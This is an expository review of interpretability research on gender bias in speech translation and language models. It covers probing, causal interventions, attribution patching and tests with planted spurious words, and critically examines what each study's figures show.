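Recording the same words in two voices separates what a person says from how they sound, which hiding a sound cannot do. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) did this with synthetic speech in *Voice or Stereotype?*. They wrote passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin about stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics, with no words that revealed the speaker's gender. They had a male and a female voice read each passage, then asked five speech models to state the speaker's gender. The table shows how often the models' answers did not match the gender of the voice.

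| Model | Topic matches voice | Neutral topic | Topic clashes: English | Topic clashes: Spanish | Topic clashes: Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Most of the models evidently used both the content and the voice, although Liu and colleagues write that every model decides from the content instead of the voice. Their description fits GPT-4o-audio, but Kimi-Audio followed the voice every time in English and Spanish, and Gemini was nearly always right when the topic was neutral. Because only the topic or the voice changed, the result identifies the influence of a stereotype without attribution scores.

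The models had to name a gender, which is a different task from choosing an adjective ending in Italian. The same recordings would work for translation into a language that marks the speaker's gender. A researcher could see whether a system that writes *curiosa* for the female voice switches to *curioso* for the male one, and whether "I" scores highly only when the system switches.

### Information a system has but doesn't use

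A system might misgender a woman because its encoder lost the gender information in her voice, or because its decoder did not use it. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal states. It trains probes to predict whether a speaker uses "she" or "he", then compares the results with translations of MuST-SHE.

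The study covered the same Transformer and two newer systems, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, which connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter. The table gives averages over Spanish, French and Italian. A probe score of about 50 is no better than guessing.

| System | Probe score (F1) | Accuracy: women | Accuracy: men |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% |
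| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% |

The two newer systems translate better overall but are much worse at matching women's gender. ZeroSwot loses most of the gender information in the adapter, since the probe scored 89.6 just before it. In SeamlessM4T, the probe scored only 68.5 even before the adapter, which made gender even harder to detect. The adapter makes speech resemble the text that the translation model takes as input, and it apparently discards much of what text doesn't contain.

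Across systems and languages, probe scores and gender accuracy correlated almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). But the nine data points come from only three systems, which also differ in design and training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears.

The Transformer's errors are more informative. Its probe recognised about 99 per cent of the women, so their gender was readable in nearly every case where the system misgendered them. Fucci and colleagues counted 33 cases in Spanish, 33 in French and 38 in Italian where the system used a masculine form for a woman whom the probe had identified correctly. The system used a feminine form for a correctly identified man two to four times per language.

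One woman introduced herself "As a researcher, a professor and a new parent". The system translated "researcher" with the feminine *ricercatrice* but "professor" with the masculine *professore*. It must have had some evidence of her gender, or at least a reason to prefer the feminine, when it translated the first word, but it did not apply this to the second. For another woman, the translation used the feminine *ciudadana democrática* ("democratic citizen") and the masculine *un constructor de puente* ("a bridge builder") in the same sentence.

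The researchers suggest that occupational stereotypes outweighed the voice in these examples, though a masculine default could also explain them. Other errors seem to occur because the system misidentifies whom a word describes. In one French case, it described a man as *impliquée* ("involved", feminine), perhaps because it linked the word to the feminine noun for "community".

A probe has the opposite weakness to a flip test. It shows that a classifier trained to find some information can do so, but not that the system uses that information. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that grade translations. Probes could read the speaker's gender from several of these models, including one built on the speech recogniser Whisper. Yet the Whisper-based model preferred a translation in the correct gender to one in the wrong gender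 only 51 to 53 per cent of the time, so an auditor could not rely on it to detect misgendering.

Researchers can test directly whether a model uses the information by erasing it and seeing what changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the procedure, which includes the kind of control that the flip tests lack. Erasing the property has to reduce the model's performance more than erasing the same amount of random information does, and restoring the property should bring performance back.

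Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, removed the gender information that a linear classifier could detect in two speech recognisers. On audiobook recordings, Wav2Vec2's word error rate rose from 2.76 to 2.77 per cent and HuBERT's from 2.07 to 2.90 per cent. The researchers describe the effects as minimal, although HuBERT's error rate increased by 40 per cent. Without a random control, we cannot tell whether HuBERT had used the speaker's gender or the erasure had simply damaged the model.

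A system rarely needs the speaker's gender to transcribe English, but it does to translate "I have become a student" into Italian. So if the translation system uses the gender information that the probe detects, erasing that information from the Transformer's encoder should make the feminine *diventata* much rarer for women. Fucci and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

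## Pronoun resolution in language models: attribution beside causal intervention

Experiments that change a model's internal states and observe the effect are easier to run in a language model that only writes English than in a translation system. To translate "The mechanic called because she had finished" into Spanish, a system has to link "she" to the mechanic and then produce the right feminine forms. An error could come from either step, or from an unexpected choice of noun. An English language model lets researchers study coreference (whom a pronoun refers to) without the second step. The model continues a sentence with "he" or "she", so researchers can read the result without a grammatical analyser.

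These tests match translation imperfectly because most of them supply the noun and have the model predict the pronoun, whereas a translation system receives the pronoun and has to produce the noun's gender. A prompt such as "The nurse said that" also contains no gender cue, so it measures prior bias rather than coreference.

### Giving the default a score of its own

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied an LSTM trained on Wikipedia text. Their method splits each prediction into what came from a chosen word or phrase and what came from everywhere else. It divides the hidden state h, the list of numbers that the network carries from word to word, into two parts. The score z of each possible next word then divides in the same way:

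h = β + γ

z = Dβ + Dγ + b

Here β is the part from the chosen phrase and γ is the rest. D converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary word, and b is an intercept, a fixed number that the model adds to a word's score for any input. The network's gates, which control how much information the hidden state keeps, also have intercepts, and the researchers can calculate their contribution. A masculine default can therefore get its own score instead of staying hidden in the baseline, as it did in the invented system with "mechanic" and "she".

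The gates complicate the division because they pass sums through nonlinear functions. Suppose an intercept and a word each add 1 to a sum. Since tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(2) is 0.96, whichever is counted first gets 0.76 and the other gets the remaining 0.20. Jumelet and colleagues average over every order, which gives each 0.48. The gates also multiply a word's contribution by signals from other words, and the researchers have to decide which of these products belong to the word.

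They filled WinoBias templates with nouns with a definite gender, as in "The father likes the woman, because", and made a second set with the original job titles. Each combination of genders had 500 sentences. The table shows how often the model scored "he" above "she". The "subject alone" columns include only the contributions of the first noun phrase and the output intercept b.

| Subject, object | Gendered nouns: whole model | Gendered nouns: subject alone | Job titles: whole model | Job titles: subject alone |
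|---|---|---|---|---|
| male, male | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| male, female | 58.6% | 100% | 94.6% | 100% |
| female, male | 37.0% | 29.2% | 88.8% | 90.6% |
| female, female | 1.2% | 77.2% | 84.6% | 92.8% |

The output intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which alone makes "he" about five times as probable. Without it, the feminine subjects in the first set favour "he" in less than 1 per cent of sentences, so nouns like "woman" do favour "she". In sentences about two women, however, one noun is usually not enough to outweigh the intercept, and the model needs evidence from both. Even without the output intercept, the gate intercepts favour "he" in 85 to 98 per cent of sentences. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model's weights make the masculine the default, and that the feminine requires evidence from the input.

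Job titles such as "nurse" rarely provide enough evidence to overcome the model's default to "he". Even without the output intercept, the model favours "he" in about three quarters of sentences with stereotypically female subjects. Its outputs alone show the default, with "he" preferred in 84.6 per cent of sentences about two people in female-dominated jobs. The decomposition also locates the default in fixed terms that do not depend on the input words.

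A model's default doesn't have to be the form that was most common in its training text. This model defaults to "he", which was nearly four times as common as "she", but it also defaults to singular verbs, although the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common.

The evidence that the model resolves pronouns is weaker. Either pronoun is acceptable after "The father likes the woman, because", so the model's choice can't be scored as right or wrong. Jumelet and colleagues infer successful resolution because masculine nouns contribute to "he" and feminine nouns to "she". A model that raised the probability of "he" after any masculine noun, without treating the noun as the pronoun's referent, would show the same pattern.

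The size of the scores also depends on how the method treats the intercepts. An earlier version of the paper always put the intercept first in the order, as the original method did, and the figure in the bottom row was then 50.0 per cent instead of 77.2 per cent. The main conclusion held, but the contribution of a single noun changed considerably with the same model and outputs.

### Words behind right and wrong pronouns

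The LSTM study identified a default, but its artificial sentences don't show which words mislead a model in ordinary text. Yin and Neubig used contrastive explanations to look for such words in GPT-2's input. On their gender-agreement sentences, contrastive erasure (their name for occlusion) did better than contrastive gradients. It ranked an average of only 0.09 other tokens above the name that determines the gender.

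For ordinary text, they took 500 Wikipedia sentences per predicted word, computed contrasts with 10,000 alternative words, and grouped the alternatives that had similar explanations. When the predicted word was "he", the alternatives "she", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group, so the model uses similar context to choose "he" over each of them. Names such as "James" and "Veronica" and other gendered words in the sentence usually supported the right gender. When GPT-2 wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, it was often influenced by a gender-neutral name, or by names and pronouns of the other gender.

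These errors look more like failures to link the right words than like occupational stereotyping. But Yin and Neubig don't report how many there were, and they didn't replace the misleading names to see whether the pronoun changed.

A user study tested whether the explanations help people predict the model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of each sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 gave a higher probability. GPT-2 ranked the correct word higher in half of the sentences.

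| Explanation shown | Correct guesses: all | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

The best explanations raised the students' accuracy by about four points. An auditor cares most about the model's errors, and on those the students scored at about chance whatever they were shown. Only two of the 20 word pairs came from the gender-agreement sentences, so the experiment provides little evidence about gender in particular.

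### Replacing a model's internal states

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) intervened inside the model. Their method comes from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects the disease. The aspirin is a **mediator**, and the analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, the text corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or an attention head can be the mediator.

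The researchers measure bias as a ratio of probabilities. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The **total effect** of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the proportional change:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To measure the **direct effect**, the researchers give the model the new text but hold the mediator at its value for the old text. To measure the **indirect effect**, they give the model the old text but set the mediator to its value for the new text. Replacing internal states in this way is also called activation patching. The first two ratios in the table are real, and the last two are invented.

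| Text | Mediator's value comes from | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.14 | – |
| man | man | 13.1 | total: 93 |
| man | nurse | 11.2 | direct: 79 |
| nurse | man | 0.28 | indirect: 1 |

In this invented case, the mediator alone doubles the ratio, and most of the total effect takes other routes.

To study neurons, Vig and colleagues put 169 occupations into 17 templates like the one above. Together, about 4 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 small had the same effect as all the neurons combined. More than half of this 4 per cent were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This is partly due to the design, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word.

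The neurons also worked in combination. In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing one neuron at a time added up to 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. A method that scores each neuron separately could therefore miss most of their combined effect.

The attention experiment, which used WinoBias and Winogender, tests something closer to coreference. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and transferred the attention weights from one version to the other.

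In GPT-2 small, ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144, and the six most useful were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. One influential head attended from the pronoun to the person the stereotype suggests, while another attended to the other person. In the Italian studies, Manna and colleagues could only observe that some heads attended to the pronoun, whereas the transfer here shows that the attention weights affect the continuation.

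These results describe sentences in which the stereotype had the expected effect. For GPT-2 small, the researchers kept only 87 of 160 WinoBias examples, dropping those with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. The average total effect was 0.25 with this filter and 0.12 without it. The concentration in a few heads also appeared in two other models that predict the next word, but in BERT it depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

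### What an intervention establishes

If replacing a head's attention weights makes "was screaming" more likely, those weights can affect the choice in that sentence. An attribution score only estimates such an effect. The connection is clear in attribution patching, which Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe as a linear approximation of activation patching:

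effect ≈ (z* − z) · ∂M/∂z

Here z is a component's state for the original text, z* is its state for the altered text, and M is usually the difference between the scores of two possible outputs. This resembles gradient × input, but the baseline is a real alternative text instead of zeros.

The approximation can fail where the model is far from linear. Adding up the scores can also lose information, because Haklay and colleagues found that positive and negative scores at different words in a sentence can cancel out. In a GPT-2 task about names, switching between totals that allowed this cancellation and totals that did not changed 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of connections. Using different samples of the data, with the scores totalled the same way, changed only 3.9 per cent.

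The approximation is faster than an exact search, which has to run the model again for each component and many more times for combinations. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses gradients to search for groups of components that matter together. On Winogender sentences in GPT-2 medium, this search was 229 times faster than adding components one by one and performed almost as well. Researchers can therefore use attribution to narrow the search and then test the result with an intervention.

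Interventions also have weaknesses. A patched model combines states from two texts, and real sentences may never produce that combination. A similar objection applies to occlusion. An intervention's effect also shows what a component can do, but other components might do the same if it were missing.

The meaning of the effect also depends on the replacement word. Changing "nurse" to "man" removes a stereotype, but it also adds a word that is masculine by definition. If an unbiased model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", and the same ratio of 13.1 after "man", its total effect would still be 12.1 because of the meaning of "man". The components that Vig and colleagues found may therefore handle gender in general as well as stereotypes. Researchers still use this contrast. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) includes it among its tests of methods for tracing circuits, the small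 parts of a network that carry out a task.

### Stereotypes and real gender cues share components

Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested this overlap directly in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, in *GKnow*. Their prompts include stereotypical ones, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", and factual ones, such as "The woman is nice, isn't". For each type of prompt, they used a form of attribution patching with integrated gradients to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's behaviour. In Llama, a circuit for stereotypical prompts fully recovered the model's performance on one set of factual prompts.

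They then used integrated gradients to pick the neurons most important for stereotypical predictions and set them to zero. The table shows Llama's average probabilities before and after they switched off 50 neurons.

| Prompts | Neurons | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | intact | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotypical | 50 off | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
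| Factual | intact | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual | 50 off | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The attribution scores evidently found neurons that affect pronoun resolution, but those neurons are involved in factual gender as well as stereotypes. An auditor who tested only the stereotypical prompts would consider the change an improvement and miss the damage to the factual ones. Veloso and Schütze call the two kinds of gender severely entangled. The overlap is not complete, however, since the expected answer lost about 31 per cent of its probability on stereotypical prompts and 13 per cent on factual ones.

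Shan and Mueller (2025) are more optimistic in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They applied a sparse autoencoder to Gemma-2-9B. This second network re-expresses the model's internal states as many features that are easier to interpret than neurons. When they removed the features with the highest attribution scores for matching names to genders, name recognition improved by 0.75 per cent and a measure of gender bias in occupations fell by 6 per cent.

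Features may separate stereotypes from other knowledge better than neurons do, but a 6 per cent reduction leaves most of the bias in place. The approach also failed for education, where removing the attributed features made the model's assumptions about occupations more biased.

Results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the connections most responsible for bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2 changed noticeably after fine-tuning. An auditor who had traced gender bias in TowerBase would therefore have to repeat the work for TowerInstruct, its fine-tuned version. Disrupting the connections in GPT-2 and Llama 2 also harmed the models' performance on other language tasks.

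Researchers can also intervene in the training data to test where a stereotype comes from, rather than where the model stores it. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents that mention stereotyped occupations. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank for both male- and female-dominated occupations, at both model sizes tested.

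### Context, recency and stereotype

The most informative recent experiment, reported in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), separates the stereotype from two other influences on the pronoun. It covers ten open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one example, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", and a customer "felt energetic; she had slept deeply". The model must then fill in the pronoun in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair."

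Each explanation predicts a different answer. A model that has linked the technician to the earlier pronoun will write "they", one that repeats the most recent pronoun will write "she", and one that follows the stereotype will write "he". People make almost no errors on such sentences, but in earlier tests adding a single sentence about another person reduced models' accuracy by 34 per cent.

For each influence, the researchers trained a procedure to find a group of directions in the model's internal state that carries it. They then copied only that part of the state produced by one text into the state produced by another, and checked whether the pronoun changed as predicted. In the six models they searched layer by layer, it did so in 60 to 100 per cent of cases at the best layer for each influence. Each part can therefore change the pronoun, but this doesn't show how much the model normally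 relies on it.

The part for recency was distinct, but the parts for the link and the stereotype overlapped. Both connect a pronoun to the occupation, but the link comes from the context and the stereotype comes from training. A high attention weight on "technician" could therefore reflect either the stereotype or the correct pronoun.

Trinley and colleagues also identified attention heads that carry an occupation together with its pronoun, and switched them off. In OLMo-1B, switching off 11 such heads reduced accuracy from 94 to 16 per cent, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected heads had no more effect than random ones, which shows why the random control matters.

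A simple formula combining the three influences reproduced the models' pronoun probabilities closely, with similarities of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as explaining 91 to 99.5 per cent of behaviour, which overstates the result. A formula with only the correct link already reached 0.70 to 0.98.

They also conclude that recency and stereotype matter most, because leaving the link out of the formula barely changed its fit. But the formula gives recency and stereotype a separate weight for each of the three pronouns, and gives the link only one weight. The recency and stereotype terms can therefore also account for a general preference for "he" or "she".

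The sentences are built from English templates, and Trinley and colleagues warn that languages with more gender marking might involve entirely different mechanisms. Manna and colleagues recommended activation patching for translation too, but the three-way test would need changes because Italian and Spanish occupation nouns have only masculine and feminine forms, so at least two of the three explanations always predict the same form. Researchers would have to compare several versions of each sentence, changing the linked pronoun, the most recent pronoun and the occupation one at a time.

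## Planted biases: tests in which the right explanation is known

Interventions in a language model can show that changing a word or an attention head changes a pronoun, but not how much each word contributed to the model's original choice. Nobody knows the true contributions in an ordinary model, so we can't check whether an attribution is correct.

Researchers can know which word explains a model's output if they plant the bias themselves. They change the training data so that a chosen word predicts a certain output, and they check that the trained model has learned this rule. Then they test whether an attribution method gives that word the highest score.

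### A false link between "however" and *tu*

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, planted a bias in an English–French translation system. Their four-step attribution method uses only the system's outputs, so it also works on commercial services.

1. A separate network turns the source sentence into a list of numbers, changes the numbers slightly at random, and turns them back into a sentence. Variants of "Students said they looked forward to his class" include "Students said they looked around to his class" and "Producers said they looked forward to his cities".
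2. The system translates 50 or 100 of these variants.
3. For each word of the original translation, a statistical model estimates how the word's chance of appearing depends on which source words are still there.
4. A program sorts the source and output words into groups, so that strongly linked words end up together.

The model in the third step is a logistic regression:

P(output word appears) = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ)

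Here xᵢ is 1 if source word i is still in the variant and 0 if it isn't, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The coefficient θᵢ is the attribution score. The regression also estimates the uncertainty of each coefficient, which the grouping takes into account.

To plant the bias, the researchers took about 6,000 sentence pairs with informal French, such as *tu* for "you", and put "However" at the start of the English side. They added a million pairs without that word in the English. "However" therefore always came with informal French in the training data, although its meaning has nothing to do with formality.

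The trained system translated "However, you might think this is good" with a sentence that begins *Tu peux penser*. The method found a strong link from "however" to both *tu* and *peux*, the verb form that goes with *tu*. When the researchers removed "However", the system switched to formal French, which confirms that the word had caused the informal translation.

This bias closely resembles a gender bias. English "you" doesn't specify formality, but its French translation must be formal or informal, and an irrelevant word determined which form the system used. But the evidence for the method is a single sentence, which the researchers chose because it contained the planted word. They don't report how often the method finds the link between that word and the form used, or whether it finds similar links in a system without the planted bias. The system's attention weights also showed the link,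 so the example doesn't show that either method is better.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then applied the method to Microsoft's Azure translation service, where they had no planted answer to check against. When the English left gender open, Azure tended to use masculine French forms for doctors, professors and people described as smart or talented, but used feminine forms for people described as charming or compassionate, such as a dancer. The method linked "charming" to *danseuse* (a female dancer) and "doctor" to the masculine *ce* ("this"). Such links were much weaker in a plural sentence that required no choice of gender.

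The researchers think grammar explains neither link. That is convincing for "charming", which isn't needed to translate "dancer". But *ce* has to agree with *médecin*, a noun that is traditionally masculine even when the doctor is a woman, so a link from "doctor" to *ce* is expected. The scores also concern whether *danseuse* appears at all, so they mix the choice of occupation with the choice of gender. Translating the sentence without "charming" would have shown whether the adjective changed the gender.

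### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution methods much more systematically, but on classification instead of translation. They used short and long film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and Wikipedia comments, labelled toxic or harmless. They enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent with examples containing artificial words such as "#0" and "#1", and labelled these examples by one of three rules.

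- **Single word:** "#0" means one label and "#1" means the other.
- **Word in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third artificial word is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both words, and the label depends on which comes first.

For the two-word rules, they also added one of the artificial words to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a model couldn't succeed by using that word alone.

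Every BERT and LSTM model trained on the enlarged data was at least 99.7 per cent accurate on new texts containing the planted words, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The planted words must therefore have determined the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The researchers then measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked words that were planted. They used the top word for the single-word rule and the top two for the others. The table averages their figures over the nine combinations of dataset and rule, with the lowest and highest in brackets. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results, much as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do with their variants.

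| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 98% (87–100) | 61% (37–100) |
| Gradient, mean over dimensions | 42% (38–45) | 35% (20–60) |
| Gradient × input | 44% (29–59) | 82% (35–100) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 44% (29–59) | 88% (67–100) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of mask or unknown-word tokens | 65% (47–99) | 84% (71–100) |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 83% (59–100) | 85% (66–100) |

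No method was best for both models. The gradient norm found nearly every planted word in BERT, but in the LSTM it usually found only one of the two words in a pair. Gradient × input did well in the LSTM but badly in BERT. Methods that succeeded on a simple rule didn't always succeed on a harder one. In the LSTM, gradient × input found the single planted word every time in the long reviews, but only 35 per cent of the planted words when the rule depended on context.

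The methods can also contradict each other on ordinary text. In one film review, BERT's gradient norm ranked the word "eastwood" highest, while gradient × input and LIME both ranked it lowest.

Small changes in settings had large effects. Taking the mean of the gradient's dimensions instead of their norm reduced BERT's precision from 98 to 42 per cent. Integrated gradients with a mask baseline averaged 65 per cent in BERT when the researchers attributed the raw output score, and 43 per cent when they attributed the probability. LIME's average in BERT rose from 68 per cent with 100 variants to 83 per cent with 3,000. The "however" explanation used only 50 variants, so its scores may have been noisy, although its method differs from LIME in other ways.

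Using more steps for integrated gradients hardly helped. In BERT, the results with a zero baseline matched those of gradient × input at both 100 and 1,000 steps. More steps would therefore not necessarily have improved Attanasio and colleagues' Spanish and German scores.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple word-based rules in BERT. This gives some support to Hackenbuchner and colleagues' study of 60 ambiguous sentences, which used a gradient norm on OPUS-MT, a transformer like BERT. But the norm has no sign, so in the BERT tests it didn't show which label the planted words favoured.

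The planted words were also unusual by design and may have large gradients for that reason alone, as with the odd tokens in those 60 sentences. To rule this out, researchers would need to compute scores for a model that has seen "#0" and "#1" often but learned no rule about them.

The list of top-ranked words doesn't show the rule itself. A method gets a perfect score for the ordered pair by ranking "#0" and "#1" highest, but the ranking doesn't show that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores don't show interactions.

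### Biases the auditor does not suspect

Someone who already suspects "#0" can look up its score. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Their models classified images, mainly hand X-rays (by age group), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs (by breed). The planted signal was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that appeared only with one class.

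The researchers verified each bias by adding the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted a model as biased if the signal moved more than 85 per cent of these images into the planted class, and as normal if each signal moved fewer than 10 per cent.

They applied the tested methods to both kinds of model on images with a tag, and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. A method's map should resemble the ideal one for the biased model but not for the normal model.

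| Images | Gradient: biased model | Gradient: normal model | Integrated gradients: biased model | Integrated gradients: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map was even closer to the ideal map than the biased model's. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a normal model was biased.

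The maps gave little help when the images contained no tag. For most methods, maps from the biased and normal models did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an auditor normally has only one model, and its maps of ordinary images would not point to a tag that isn't there. Background blur was hard to detect even when it was present and the researchers knew about it.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating for a biased model was 4 without explanations and 3 with gradient-based maps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about planted signals. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that gave the biased model a median below 3 had been warned and saw scores from a method that tests the model's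 reliance on concepts the user names in advance.

A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes another way to compare explanations when the planted signal is unknown. According to its more optimistic subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for this purpose.

Gender audits fall between the known and unknown cases. An auditor expects stereotypes and will check words like "nurse", but may not think of "very bad", which turned feminine pronouns masculine in translations from Turkish. The auditor can find such a phrase through attribution only if the test sentences contain it.

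The false alarms probably matter more for translation than the missed signals. It is easy to interpret a high score for "nurse" as evidence of a stereotype, just as it is easy to interpret a highlighted tag as evidence of a biased classifier. But the exact false alarm rates don't carry over to scores for a dozen words, because image maps have thousands of pixels and blur at the edges.

### Graded biases and defaults

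When a planted rule has no exceptions, a correct explanation ranks the planted words first. A stereotype is only one influence among several, and its strength varies between occupations. In the invented "mechanic … she" sentence, a method could pass a ranking test by putting "she" first without showing the auditor why the translation was masculine. A correct explanation of a graded bias gives the size and sign of each word's influence, which precision doesn't measure.

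The planted words also have no other function, so a method could correctly identify the influence of "#0" and still confuse the effect of "mechanic" on the translation's vocabulary with its effect on gender. None of these planted tests used contrastive attribution.

Researchers could plant a masculine default by making masculine forms more common throughout the training data. No source word would then be the correct explanation, but an attribution method would still rank some word first. Blur in the images raises a similar problem because it is spread over the background, but unlike the masculine default, it is part of the input.

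A planted test for gender could link an ordinary word, such as "scotch", to feminine translations at different strengths. Researchers could make four versions of a set of English–German sentence pairs in which the English does not specify a person's gender. In three versions, 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the sentences with "scotch" would have feminine translations. In the fourth, "scotch" would be unrelated to gender. All four would contain more masculine than feminine forms overall.

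A model may learn a stronger or weaker link than its data contain, so the researchers would first replace "scotch" in test sentences and measure how much the balance between feminine and masculine forms changes. Faithful scores should increase with that change and stay close to zero in the fourth model. Researchers can already edit training data this way; *Rewriting History*, for example, swapped the gender of pronouns in English documents.

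### Recent tests without a planted bias

Planting a bias requires training a model, which is expensive for large systems, and many recent tests use existing models instead. They check whether the attribution scores help reproduce the output, or whether removing the high-scoring parts of the input changes it.

In part of their 2026 study, Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted their experiment with attribution maps to measure faithfulness. The new system, which received the maps, had to reproduce the existing system's translations instead of human ones. They reasoned that if a map captures how the existing system worked, it should bring the new system's output closer to the existing system's. The table shows the BLEU scores when the researchers multiplied the new system's attention scores by the map, the approach that usually worked best.

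| Map | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Gradient × input | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| Gradient | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Attention | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |

All five methods helped. The maps evidently contain real information, because random maps lowered the score by 2 to 3 points in a version of the experiment with human translations. But the ranking of the methods also depends on how the new system uses a map. For French–English, multiplying by the gradient map raised the score by 20 points, while adding the map raised it by 0.2 points.

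But these maps too depend on the finished translation, so they may help by revealing something about its words. In a 2025 experiment, Nourbakhsh and colleagues made other maps that only connected source and target words with the same part of speech, such as noun with noun. These maps don't describe any translation system, but their clues about the translation raised the French–English score to 43.5, compared with 40.0 for the best attribution map. They also beat the best attribution map for Spanish–Italian, by 40.6 to 38.4. Attribution maps did better for German–English and English–Danish.

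The 2026 study offers another explanation for the ranking. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained an additional transformer to predict the maps and measured how often it identified the three highest-scoring source words for each target word. This success rate correlated strongly with the gain in translation quality (0.88 to 0.97), so a map may help because a transformer can easily learn its patterns, whether or not the map is faithful. Neither study tested gender, although the 2025 paper suggests adding grammatical gender to the maps.

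Huang and Chan tested attribution methods on two large language models, Llama and Mistral, and found that established methods did not always beat random scores, which they included as a control. In one model, random scores averaged 0.499 on comprehensiveness, the test that removes high-scoring words. Integrated gradients also averaged 0.499, plain gradients 0.490, and the best method, Huang and Chan's own, only 0.520. The differences were larger in the other model, where random scores averaged 0.779 and plain gradients 0.878.

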